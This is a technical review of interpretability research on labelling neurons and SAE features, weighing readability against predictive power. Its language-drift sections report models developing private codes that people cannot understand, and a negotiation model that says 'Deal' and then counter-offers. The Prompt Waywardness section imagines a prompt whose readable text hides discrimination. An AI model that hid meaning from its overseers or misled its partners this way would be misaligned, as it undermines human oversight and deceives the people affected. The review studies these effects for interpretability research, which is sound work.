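*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that is closer to a test of labels, because it scores a garbled text by how well frozen models can rebuild the original sentence from it. The search starts by shuffling the sentence's words and inserting exclamation marks. It then replaces tokens to make the original sentence as probable as possible, given the garbled text, for Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B together.

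In a test of the results, models read a garbled passage and answered plain-English questions about it. One set of passages described entities that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other contained 100 fairly easy maths problems. The table gives the average share of correct answers for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o.

| Passages and models | Original text | Shuffled words | Garbled text after the search |
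|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities, search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented entities, other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths problems, search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths problems, other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled texts contain all the original words, so the search must have added something that the models could use. But the models lost much more on the maths problems, which depend on how several facts fit together. A question about an invented company's share price can be easy if "20%" is still visible in the garbled passage.

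Many of the original words remain in these texts, and Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they excluded those words. They also found that the model's internal representation of a garbled passage moved closer to that of the original as the model processed the question. The question apparently helps the model determine how the words relate to each other. A garbled label might likewise predict activations well on some evaluation texts and poorly on others.

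Training makes models better at reading garbled text. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on garbled maths problems and tested them on new ones. The models got 31.8% right on average, compared with 20.6% after training on the ordinary versions. This is a small example of models learning to read a code, although they still got most of the problems wrong.

Garbled text can also replace ordinary text as training material. Duan and colleagues garbled the instructions in a set of 1,000 instructions with answers, leaving the answers unchanged. Llama-3-70B scored 0.748 on a broad benchmark after training on this set and 0.760 after training on the original, but only 0.627 when random tokens replaced the instructions. The evidence from smaller models is weaker because the choice of instructions affected their scores less. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 with garbled instructions and 0.582 with no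 instructions.

### Readable text with no connection to the task

A clear text can also fail to help people because it is irrelevant. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (*Prompt Waywardness*, 2021) studied continuous prompts, which are lists of vectors that researchers feed to a model in place of words. To interpret such a prompt, one can replace each vector with the word whose vector is closest to it. They asked whether people can learn anything from the resulting text about what the prompt does.

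They trained prompts for five classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, with GPT-2 as the frozen model. The training objective had two parts:

loss = error on the task + γ × distance from a chosen text

The experiment used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks, half of them instructions for other tasks and half random sentences, with γ set to 0.01. The prompts lost between 0.6% and 2.3% of their accuracy on average, depending on the task. In four of the five tasks, the nearest words matched the chosen text almost completely. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

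Choosing a correct description of the task instead reduced accuracy by 1.6% on average, about as much as choosing an irrelevant text. The problem was worse in larger models. On one task, the loss fell from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest, so the largest model stayed almost fully accurate even with an irrelevant text.

A label can predict well when people cannot understand it because infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, and the model responds to each vector's exact position. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants. Its nearest words describe a fair procedure, but the prompt discriminates against a minority. They also warn that searching for prompts by rewarding both usefulness and readability may produce a readable text and a useful prompt that have no connection to each other.

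### Why labels are only an analogous case

The reader receives a label only as words, so the loophole that Khashabi and colleagues found does not exist here. A reader that sees only "Draw a conclusion from two facts" has no hidden vectors from which it could learn that the feature is really about news. Their result is a warning about a different step, which is interpreting an optimised object by translating it into the nearest words.

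The garbled prompts are a closer comparison because they consist of ordinary tokens, but they only have to produce certain responses. A label has to tell a reader which inputs activate a feature, including inputs that nobody used in the search. The prompt experiments also began with a readable text, so a good readable answer was certain to exist, whereas a polysemantic neuron may have no good readable label. And most labelling pipelines don't search token by token.

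A text, including a feature label, may contain information that its plain reading doesn't show, and a frozen model can use it. We can't tell from the experiments how often this happens with labels.

### Language drift

Under the recoding argument, two models could abandon the ordinary meanings of words. Researchers who trained pairs of models to communicate found that this happens, and they call it language drift.

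In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained models to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each side valued the items differently and could not see the other's values. The models first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against each other and were rewarded with the value of the items they won. When the researchers updated both models during practice, the language diverged from human language, so they froze one model and trained only the other, with one round of imitating people after every four rounds of practice.

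This kept the messages mostly fluent. Practice raised the model's average score against its frozen partner from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3. Lewis and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the model's hard bargaining, which made people walk away without a deal.

Their strongest model, which also simulated how the conversation might continue, sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Human partners found this frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the model learned to do this from the human dialogues, where such words usually come at the end and the other side rarely keeps negotiating. If so, the model was using "Deal" for its effect on a simulated partner and not for its ordinary meaning.

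*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) provides the clearest measurements. Lee and colleagues started with two models that could already translate, one from French into English and the other from English into German. They then rewarded the first model whenever its English helped the second produce the right German, and trained the second on whatever English the first produced. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

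| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German writer learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, rewarded only for the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with an added reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with added rewards for fluency and for matching an image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Joint training improved the German by about 8 points and worsened the English by about 15. Training only the second model achieved roughly three quarters of the German improvement without any drift.

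One pair of models began to use "punk" for "child", an actual case of the recoding that the proof allows. The first model wrote of a punk sitting on something broken, and the second correctly produced the German for a child sitting on a rock. "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 cases where the human translation had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. The models also used the most common English words much less than before, possibly because those words do little to distinguish one sentence from another.

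Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to reward plausible English, which restored much of the grammar. But some words still changed meaning, and details such as the colour of a man's jacket disappeared. Rewarding plausibility wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a sentence about a punk on a rock may be about as plausible as one about a child. Each sentence in the data described a photograph, so they added a reward for English that matched the photograph, and after that they found no exchanged words. Both rewards also improved the German, so keeping the English readable didn't reduce success at the task in this experiment. The models were tiny by current standards, though, and large language models may drift less or in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test for private codes in their large language models by paraphrasing the explanations.

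### Drift in fluent and accurate sentences

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested whether people could understand drifting language. A speaker model described one of two similar pictures, and a listener tried to pick the right one. When the speaker and listener had invented their own language, the listener was right 98% of the time, while people given the same messages were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

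Starting from English helped only partly. With captions from a model trained to write ordinary captions, people picked the right picture 78% of the time. After reward training together with a listener, the model's captions led that listener to the right picture 82% of the time, but people only 62%. Lazaridou and colleagues then added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its distribution over texts away from that of the original caption model. This raised people's success to 69%, still below the 78% without reward training.

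Drift can be structural, semantic or pragmatic. In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical, as when a speaker model kept repeating the word "camping". In semantic drift, a word changes its meaning, as when "tree" came to mean the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is fluent and true, but it conveys more between the speaker and listener models than it would to a person. For example, one speaker described a picture with "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures the listener had to choose between. The listener still chose correctly, perhaps because the two models had come to use the sentence for a yellow hat, or even for a darker image.

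Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind to detect, because tests of a sentence's grammar or accuracy find nothing wrong. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker model choose only from captions that people had written for the picture. When training changed only how the speaker chose, the listener model succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training also changed how both models processed images, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%, even though the speaker was still using only human-written captions.

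The best remedy in their experiments was to leave the caption model unchanged, have it write 20 captions and train a second component to choose one. The better of two versions reached 86% accuracy with human listeners. Training affects only which caption is chosen, so it can't corrupt the grammar, but it can still favour captions that have a private meaning for the listener.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried a frozen listener, trained beforehand on human captions. For the other version of the caption chooser, this raised success with people from 81% to 86%. Success with the listener was 93%, so the gap between the listener and people fell from 11 percentage points to 7. An explainer trained against a frozen reader may therefore still get part of its score from descriptions that work less well for people.

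## What predictive power does a readable label give up?

Requiring a label to be readable reduces its predictive power only if every label that predicts best is unreadable. Nobody can check this directly, because there are too many possible texts to score. Researchers have instead compared short English labels with other formats, such as tables of tokens, logical formulas and weighted lists of concepts. Some of these predict much better than a short phrase. But the gaps are a poor measure of how much predictive power is lost to readability, because a weak explainer can also cause them.

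### The best readable label and the best label

Let T be the set of all possible texts and N the set of readable ones. S(t) is the score of a text t for one feature, given a fixed reader and fixed test texts. Every readable text is also in T, so the best score in N can't be higher than the best score in T:

max S(t) over N ≤ max S(t) over T

The difference between the two sides is the predictive power lost by requiring a readable label. It is zero if at least one of the best-scoring texts is readable. For the "54" feature, "The number 54, written in digits" lets a competent reader predict every activation, so no unreadable label could predict better.

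The inequality compares the best labels that exist, but researchers only have the labels they found. Call the distance between a label's score and the best score in its set its shortfall. Then:

measured gap = price of readability + shortfall of the readable label − shortfall of the unrestricted label

Suppose the best readable label for a feature scores 0.80 and the best text of any kind scores 0.85. If an explainer finds a readable label that scores 0.50 and a search over all texts finds one that scores 0.70, the measured gap is 0.20, but requiring readability lowers the best possible score by only 0.05. If the search had found nothing better than 0.45, the readable label would have scored higher. Melamed and colleagues' search fell far short of the best prompt, returning garbled prompts although a perfect readable one existed.

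The inequality also requires the freer set to include the readable labels, and many alternative formats don't include them. For example, a table with one value per token can't express "'stop' after 'don't'", so either the table or a readable label could predict activations better.

### What a short label leaves out

Features with several unrelated triggers are the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a feature is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest. Academic citations account for 60% of its activations, HTTP requests for 25% and Korean text for 15%. A label that names only some of these triggers never marks an inactive token, so its precision is 1. If r is its recall and p is the share of tokens on which the feature is on, the simulation score is:

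score = √( r(1 − p) / (1 − rp) )

For a rare feature this is close to √r.

| Label | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Academic citations" | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| "Academic citations or HTTP requests" | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| "Academic citations, HTTP requests or Korean text" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A label that names only the first trigger scores fairly well, although it misses 40% of the activations. Adding the second trigger raises the score by 0.15 and adding the third raises it by another 0.08, so an explainer limited to short labels improves its score little by including the third.

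The full list is only seven words long and fails only on coherence, so readability reduces predictive power here only if a readable label has to express a single idea. If it does, the explainer can either name one trigger or write a vague label that covers all three, such as "specialised text". A vague label with perfect recall needs a precision of about 60% to match the 0.77 score of "academic citations", and with a precision of 10% it scores only 0.30. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes this as a common fault of methods that allow only one description per neuron, and proposes splitting a neuron's behaviour into separate groups before labelling it.

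Length becomes a problem when a label has to list forty triggers instead of three. OpenAI warned in 2023 that some neurons may behave in ways that nobody can describe briefly.

Labels also rarely indicate how strong an activation will be. Suppose a feature has the value 10 on half of its active tokens and 2 on the other half. A reader who knows exactly which tokens are active, but predicts the same value for all of them, scores 0.83. A longer label, such as "legal language, especially in contracts", could raise the score if the strong activations have something in common.

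Some features depend on exact tokens, which people don't normally see. Many language models treat "54" at the start of a line and "54" after a space as different tokens, and a feature might respond to only one of them. A label can state this condition in English, but readers have to know how the model splits text to understand it.

English may also have no word for some features. OpenAI raises the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that people don't understand or have never named. This is the hardest loss to establish, because the label is equally poor whether the right word doesn't exist or the explainer failed to find it. If the word doesn't exist, someone could also invent it.

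With enough length, English could express everything a readable label leaves out, except perhaps concepts that English lacks. For example, a person could read a neuron's full table of tokens aloud, but GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so this would take about 14 hours per neuron at one entry per second. Readable labels therefore lose predictive power mostly because they have to be short and coherent, and much less because they are written in English.

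### Tables and token patterns

Bills and colleagues compared their GPT-2 labels with a lookup table, as Atkinson and Feucht describe. For each neuron, the table stores its average activation on each token in the vocabulary. The predicted activation is the stored average for the current token, regardless of the tokens before it.

The table perfectly predicts the activations of a neuron that responds to 200 unrelated tokens wherever they occur, while a short label would predict them very poorly. But for the feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the table gives every "stop" the same low value. So on ordinary text it scores 0.32, the same as the broad label "the word 'stop'", while a readable label that mentions both contexts scores 1.

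Bills and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the highest entries in each table and asked it to write a label from them. This is a good way to measure how much predictive power a sentence loses, because the label and the table draw on the same information. According to the paper's contribution notes, Dan Mossing found many of the less trivial neurons, including some for similes, by comparing labels with these token baselines. A simile depends on how words are combined, so a table of single tokens will tend to miss it.

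Patterns of several tokens can include some context. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an improved version of a method called Neuron to Graph (N2G), which builds such patterns automatically:

1. Take a text that activates the feature and cut tokens from the beginning, as long as the activation stays at half its original strength or more.
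2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard.
3. Add padding at the beginning to check whether the feature depends on its position in the text.
4. Combine the patterns from up to 16 texts into a tree.

For example, "I told you, don't stop" might shrink to "'t stop", which would also match "can't stop". The "'t" would stay because the feature turns off without it.

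Gao and colleagues measured recall on another 16 activations. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right but missed almost half of the activations. Another feature's patterns had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

They then predicted the value of each SAE feature at layer 8 from its patterns while GPT-2 small was running, rebuilt the activation from these predictions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. The model did better than it would with only bigrams explained, meaning predictions based on the current token alone. Autoencoders with more features, and with fewer of them active at a time, gave better results.

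This experiment shows that simple patterns of tokens capture some of what a network does, but not that they capture more than English labels would. Gao and colleagues chose N2G because it takes little compute, and they describe it as far less expressive than English labels. The patterns also aren't necessarily easier or harder to read than English. Anyone can understand "'t stop", but few people could make sense of a tree with dozens of branches.

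### Replacing part of a network with English labels

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a similar replacement with ordinary one-sentence labels. They used a transcoder on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts a layer component's output from its input. Theirs had 32,768 features, with 32 active on each token. Llama 3 8B read each label with a passage and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should activate on the last token. This took 327 million predictions for 10,000 passages.

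Llama's ratings were far too high on average, so Paulo and Belrose rescaled them to give each feature roughly the right distribution of values. They then kept the 32 highest predictions and ran the rest of the model. The model predicted the next token about as well as a version of Pythia trained on only 10–15% of the data. Setting the component's output to zero had a similar effect, so the labels preserved almost none of the component's contribution. Part of the drop in performance came from the transcoder, which alone reduced the model to the level of a version trained on 25% of the data.

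Paulo and Belrose mainly blame low specificity, which is the share of inactive cases that a reader correctly marks as inactive. It averaged about 80%. Because the transcoder has 32,768 features, about 6,500 would be wrongly marked as active on each token, while only 32 are active. Even a specificity of 99% would leave over 300 false activations per token. The average feature is active on only 0.1% of tokens. If its label catches every activation but has a specificity of 80%, the label's correlation with an on-off version of the feature is about 0.06.

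This is probably the best evidence that current labels omit details that the network uses. Readable labels might still be able to include those details. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that the labels mention the differences. Part of the poor result may also come from the reader, an 8-billion-parameter model that might misapply a good label. The rescaling also mattered a lot. When it used the exact distribution of true values in the test passages, the model did better than with the component's output set to zero, even though the labels were the same.

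### Logical formulas

Logical formulas are closer to English than lookup tables are. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combined simple concepts with AND, OR and NOT to describe neurons in image and language networks. Their image experiment covered the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that recognises scenes. People had already outlined objects and other concepts in the test pictures, so the researchers could compare the region where a neuron was active with the region that each concept occupied:

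IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

The intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the regions match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. For one neuron, "water" had an IoU of 0.14 and "river" 0.08. "Water OR river" reached 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" reached 0.16. The last formula means "water or rivers that aren't blue", so in this case the label that fit slightly better was only slightly harder to read. Even the best formula matched the neuron's active region poorly.

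The average IoU rose as Mu and Andreas allowed longer formulas, with diminishing returns beyond ten concepts. Some increase was bound to happen, because a search that allows ten concepts can still choose a formula with one, and it selects formulas by the same IoU that measures their quality. An increase on the same pictures therefore can't show whether a formula describes real structure in the neuron or just happens to fit those pictures.

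Another weakness of short labels was that several neurons often shared the same one. With a limit of one concept, only 42% of the concepts used as labels belonged to a single neuron, compared with 97% of the formulas when the limit was three. Three concepts are still easy to read, so most of this gain doesn't require long formulas. But three concepts can form vastly more formulas than one, so two neurons would rarely share a formula even if the extra concepts were noise.

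The method also fits formulas only to a neuron's highest activations, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Their version divides the activations into ranges and finds a formula for each one. This describes more of the neuron's behaviour, but with five ranges the full description contains 15 concepts per neuron, which other researchers consider rather hard to understand.

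### Weighted lists of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, made that criticism, and proposed a format that covers the whole range of activations with fewer concepts. Each label is a short list of concepts with weights, and the predicted activation on an image x is:

prediction = w₁ × P(concept 1 is in x) + w₂ × P(concept 2 is in x) + …

To measure how much the strongest activations matter, researchers set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. One earlier method bases its labels on only the 15 images that activate a neuron most, and those accounted for about 0.26% of the neuron's total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also responded more weakly to dogs and similar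 animals, which a label based on the top images would leave out.

They first fitted a model with many concepts, then built a list by adding the most useful ones one at a time. They stopped at ten concepts, or earlier if another would hardly improve the fit. They used 70% of the images for fitting and 20% for the final test. A separate image-and-text model acted as the reader by estimating which concepts were present in each test image.

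The table gives the average correlation between predicted and true activations. The first column of scores is for the best earlier method, which gives each neuron a single concept. The next is for weighted lists that use only the names in the dataset. The last is for lists that draw on a larger vocabulary, including 6,800 English nouns.

| Network | One concept | Weighted list, dataset names | Weighted list, larger vocabulary |
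|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The lists with the larger vocabulary had about twice the correlation of the single concepts in four networks and about four times in the fifth. This is the clearest gain for a less sentence-like format, but several things changed at once. The lists have more concepts and give them weights, and Oikarinen and Weng fitted the lists to all activations, while the older methods targeted only the strongest ones. Choosing the best single concept for the whole range of activations would probably close part of the gap without making the label less readable.

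The last two columns differ even though their labels have the same format. Some of the gain came from having more ordinary nouns to choose from. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the dataset names also included words that the reader model had trouble with, such as "leporid", the family that includes rabbits. Replacing "leporid" with "rabbit" would presumably make the label easier for both the model and most people to understand.

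It is less clear how readable the weights are. The label "3 × snow + 1 × dog" clearly describes a neuron that responds to snow and, more weakly, to dogs. With ten concepts, a person would have to do arithmetic to predict an activation, but could still get a rough idea from the largest weights.

The lists also leave most of the behaviour unexplained. On ResNet-50, they did little better than always predicting the neuron's average value. Their average ablation score was 0.073, compared with 0.022 for the best single concepts.

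### Several labels for one feature

An explainer can also describe a feature with several ordinary phrases, without logic or weights. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf et al., 2025) does this for neurons and SAE features in language models. For each feature, PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each group from its 20 strongest excerpts. One GPT-2 neuron that had been considered as possibly having a single meaning got labels as different as "Personal experiences or opinions" and "Indefinite articles before contextual nouns".

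Kopf and colleagues tested each label with a form of generation scoring. They report the AUC, the probability that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than an unrelated text, so 0.5 is chance. On neurons of GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels averaged 0.85, while the single labels of Bills and colleagues averaged 0.64.

That comparison flatters PRISM, because one method gets five attempts and the other gets one. The average over all five labels was 0.65, practically the same as for the single labels. Kopf and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave each neuron labels written for other features:

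| Labels | Best of five | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the neuron | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Written for other features | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Picking the best of five wrong labels is enough to reach 0.65, so 0.85 should be compared with that score rather than with the 0.64 of the single labels. The gain is still substantial, but it shows that at least one of the five labels is usually good, not that a neuron needs all five.

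Generation scoring doesn't penalise narrow labels, so it can't measure the main benefit of a list, which is that it covers more activations than any single item. Measuring that requires a reader to predict activations on ordinary text using the whole list.

For SAE features, even the best of PRISM's five labels showed no clear gain over a method that writes one label per feature. Both methods scored 0.57 in GPT-2 small, and in Gemma PRISM scored 0.54 against the other method's 0.58. This would make sense if SAE features have fewer unrelated triggers than neurons do. But all these scores are near chance, so the labels may just have been bad.

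### Weak explainers or limits of language?

In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, labels written by people scored higher than GPT-4's. The human labels were readable, so their score is a lower bound on what readable labels can achieve, and part of GPT-4's shortfall can't be due to the limits of language. Labels also improved, while still in English, when OpenAI used a stronger explainer, or had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its label after seeing the activations. GPT-4 is now an old model, so current explainers may fall short by less.

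Readable labels can, however, score higher than the ones people write, so the human score isn't an upper bound. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method by Singh, Hsu and colleagues in which a language model summarises the short phrases that activate a feature most. On features of the language model BERT, SASC's labels scored higher than labels written by people.

SASC's developers also tested search failure more directly. They built artificial features that measured how similar a text was to a known phrase, for example one about sarcasm. SASC recovered 88% of the labels under good conditions, and about 67% when the developers limited the texts it could use or added a lot of noise to the feature. Every feature had a good short label, so the limits of language don't explain the ones SASC missed. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the texts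 came from the same dataset as the phrases.

It is much harder to prove that a label is the best one than to prove that it isn't. Finding a better label is enough to show that it isn't, but failing to find one might only mean that the search missed it. PRISM's developers, for example, first tried smaller language models and got generic descriptions. Someone who had stopped there might have concluded that the features had no specific description.

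It is possible to find the best logical formula of a given length. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which builds formulas step by step and keeps only the most promising ones at each length, as *CoSy* (2024) explains. Beam search can discard a formula that would have become the best after one more step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that discards a group of formulas only after calculating that none of them can be the best. If the best formula with three concepts has an IoU of 0.16, no other formula of that length will do better with the same concepts and pictures.

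English labels have no such guarantee, because there is no fixed list of concepts and no known region for each one. Researchers therefore usually don't know how much predictive power a readable label gives up for a given feature. They can put an upper limit on the loss, since an unreadable label can score at most 0.1 higher than a readable label that scores 0.9, but they can't easily show that the loss is large.

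### Predictions on new inputs

A freer format might also do well only on the examples used to build it. Suppose researchers choose a label by testing whether it sorts n excerpts correctly into active and inactive ones. A worthless label that amounts to tossing a coin for each excerpt gets all of them right with probability 1/2ⁿ. If there are M such labels to choose from, the expected number that pass by luck is:

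lucky labels = M / 2ⁿ

If each label's predictions were coin tosses, the expected number of labels that match all 20 excerpts by luck would be about 0.001 among 1,000 short readable candidates, and about 10³⁹ among the 10⁴⁵ possible texts of ten tokens. Bringing the second number below one would take about 150 excerpts. Real labels aren't coin tosses and no search tries all 10⁴⁵ texts, but the calculation shows why a readable label with a slightly lower score can predict new inputs better. Restricting the search to readable labels removes far more lucky labels than good ones, provided that good readable labels exist.

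Lookup tables have the same problem, since their average for a rare token may come from a single occurrence. N2G has it too, because its patterns may be too specific to the 16 texts that produced them. A recall of 0.56 with a precision of 0.97 seems to be an example of this. Long logical formulas are suspect for the same reason.

Still, the weighted lists beat the short labels. Oikarinen and Weng computed all their scores on images they hadn't used for fitting, about 10,000 of them for ResNet-50, so overfitting can't explain why the correlation doubled. Their format was also quite restricted, with at most ten concepts and one weight for each. The result suggests that readable labels don't always generalise better.

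The held-out images came from the same dataset as the others. If skiers in that dataset usually appear in front of pine trees, a list that includes "pine tree" will predict a skiing neuron's activations well on the test images but badly on pictures of summer forests. A short English label can have the same flaw, and OpenAI warns that even its high-scoring labels may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because they only describe a correlation. But a person who reads "pine tree" in a label for a skiing neuron can suspect the error and test the label with a picture of a summer forest.

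## How can the search for a label reward both properties?

A prediction score doesn't measure readability, so researchers can add a term for it, usually the probability that a language model assigns to the text. They can also get readable labels without measuring readability, by having a language model write all the candidates and keeping the one that predicts best. Both approaches produce mostly fluent labels that predict better than the initial labels. But a probable text can still be wrong or hard to understand.

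### Adding probability to the score

Let S(t) be the score of a text t with a fixed reader, and let P(t) be its probability under a model of ordinary language. The combined objective is:

J(t) = S(t) + β log P(t)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so it lowers the scores of unusual texts. The weight β determines how much predictive power the search gives up for a more ordinary text.

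When researchers train an explainer instead of searching for a single text, they can apply the same idea to everything it might write. If q(t) is the probability that the explainer writes t, they maximise:

average of S(t) under q − β × KL(q, P)

KL(q, P) is the average of log(q(t)/P(t)) under q. The reference P is usually the explainer as it was before this training. The best possible explainer gives each text its reference probability times exp(S(t)/β):

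q\*(t) = P(t) × exp(S(t)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes three steps:

1. Rearranging the formula gives S(t) = β log(q\*(t)/P(t)) + β log Z.
2. Putting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(q, q\*).
3. Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when q = q\*.

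The most probable text under q\* is also the one with the highest J(t), so training with a KL penalty and searching for a single text favour the same label.

Suppose a readable label has a reference probability of 0.1 and a score of 0.70, while a garbled one has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and a score of 0.90. The trained explainer will write the readable label 10⁸ × exp(−0.2/β) times as often as the garbled one. The two are equally likely when β is 0.2/ln(10⁸), or about 0.011, and the readable label is more likely when β is higher. The ratio changes abruptly with β, so the readable label is about 4,500 times as likely at β = 0.02, but the garbled label is about five times as likely at β = 0.01.

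A real search covers many garbled texts. If a million of them each had the same probability and score as this one, β would have to exceed 0.043 for the readable label to be more likely than all of them combined.

A high β also penalises accurate but unusual labels. For the feature that is active on academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text, adding Korean text to the label raised the score from 0.92 to 1.00. If the addition makes the label 10,000 times less probable, the penalty rises by 9.2β, which is 0.10 at β = 0.011. This is more than the 0.08 gain in score, so the search would leave out Korean text, even though the longer label is readable and predicts better.

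### An explainer trained with a KL penalty

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained explainers for SAE features with a penalty of this kind in *SAEExplainer*. As a warm start, they first trained the explainer to imitate labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features with machine-written labels. Systems that train explanations to reconstruct whole activations also use warm starts and KL penalties.

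The explainer then wrote six candidate labels for each new feature. Another language model wrote four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score was the strongest activation that any of its texts produced. He and colleagues paired the best candidate with a clearly worse one and trained the explainer on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO relies on step 1 of the proof. Z is the same for all labels of one feature, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of the worse label l from that of the better label w:

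S(w) − S(l) = β log(q(w)/P(w)) − β log(q(l)/P(l))

Training adjusts q to increase the right-hand side for each pair. β was 0.1 in one round of training and 0.15 in the next. These values aren't comparable with the 0.011 above, because DPO uses only which label was better, not how much better it was.

To test the resulting labels, a language model wrote ten sentences from each one. A sentence counted as a success if it activated the feature to at least half its known maximum. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of sentences succeeded, compared with 34% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which had served as the training examples, and 56% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model.

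The labels stayed fluent but could become longer. One began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and no sentence written from it activated the feature strongly. After both rounds, it described shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, along with cancellations and the fates of ships. All ten sentences written from the new label activated the feature strongly, but the label grew from 7 words to 17.

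The penalty limited how far each round could move the explainer, but not its total distance from the original, because the second round used the first round's explainer as the reference.

A KL penalty can't correct a reward that favours the wrong labels, either. The reward here is a form of generation scoring, which doesn't penalise narrow labels. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidates from two to six and then ten, more of the generated sentences activated the feature, but a judge became worse at using the label to recognise the feature's effect on the model's output. They suspect that choosing the candidate with the strongest activation narrows the labels.

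One of their labels, for a feature related to the programming language Dart, lists a library, a file name and several programming terms. A sentence combining these terms activated the feature more strongly than any example stored on Neuronpedia. The label is useful for writing text that activates the feature, but a person can't tell from it which terms matter.

### Penalising generic descriptions

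Rewarding probable text can also lead to generic labels, because a vague phrase like "technical terms" fits so many features. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, addressed this with MILAN, a method for labelling neurons in image networks. It represents a neuron by E, the regions that activate it most in 15 images, and looks for a description d with a high value of:

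log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. To estimate both, Hernandez and colleagues had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, then trained a captioning model and a small language model on the descriptions. When λ is 1, the formula is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely the description is given the regions.

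MILAN subtracts the log probability of the description, while J(t) adds it, so the two objectives seem to conflict. Bayes' rule shows that they don't:

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d) = log p(E | d) + (1 − λ) log p(d) − log p(E)

The last term is the same for every description. The term log p(E | d) serves as the fidelity term because it measures how well the description predicts the regions, and 1 − λ is the weight on ordinary language. Setting λ to 1 removes the reward for ordinary language, and setting it to 0 selects the most probable caption. The equation holds only approximately in practice because the two probabilities come from separately trained models.

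One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The table uses invented probabilities to show how λ affects the choice of label. The highest value in each of the last three columns marks the chosen label.

| Description | Probability given the regions | Probability for any neuron | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grass" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
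| "grass near animals" | 0.06 | 0.001 | −2.81 | −1.43 | 4.09 |
| "grass animal adjacent" | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | −13.82 | −9.67 | 6.91 |

A small λ makes the label specific without garbling it as a large λ does. Hernandez and colleagues found that the full penalty tended to produce disfluent descriptions because it discourages common words such as "the". They set λ to 0.2 and applied the formula only to 50 descriptions that were already probable under the captioning model.

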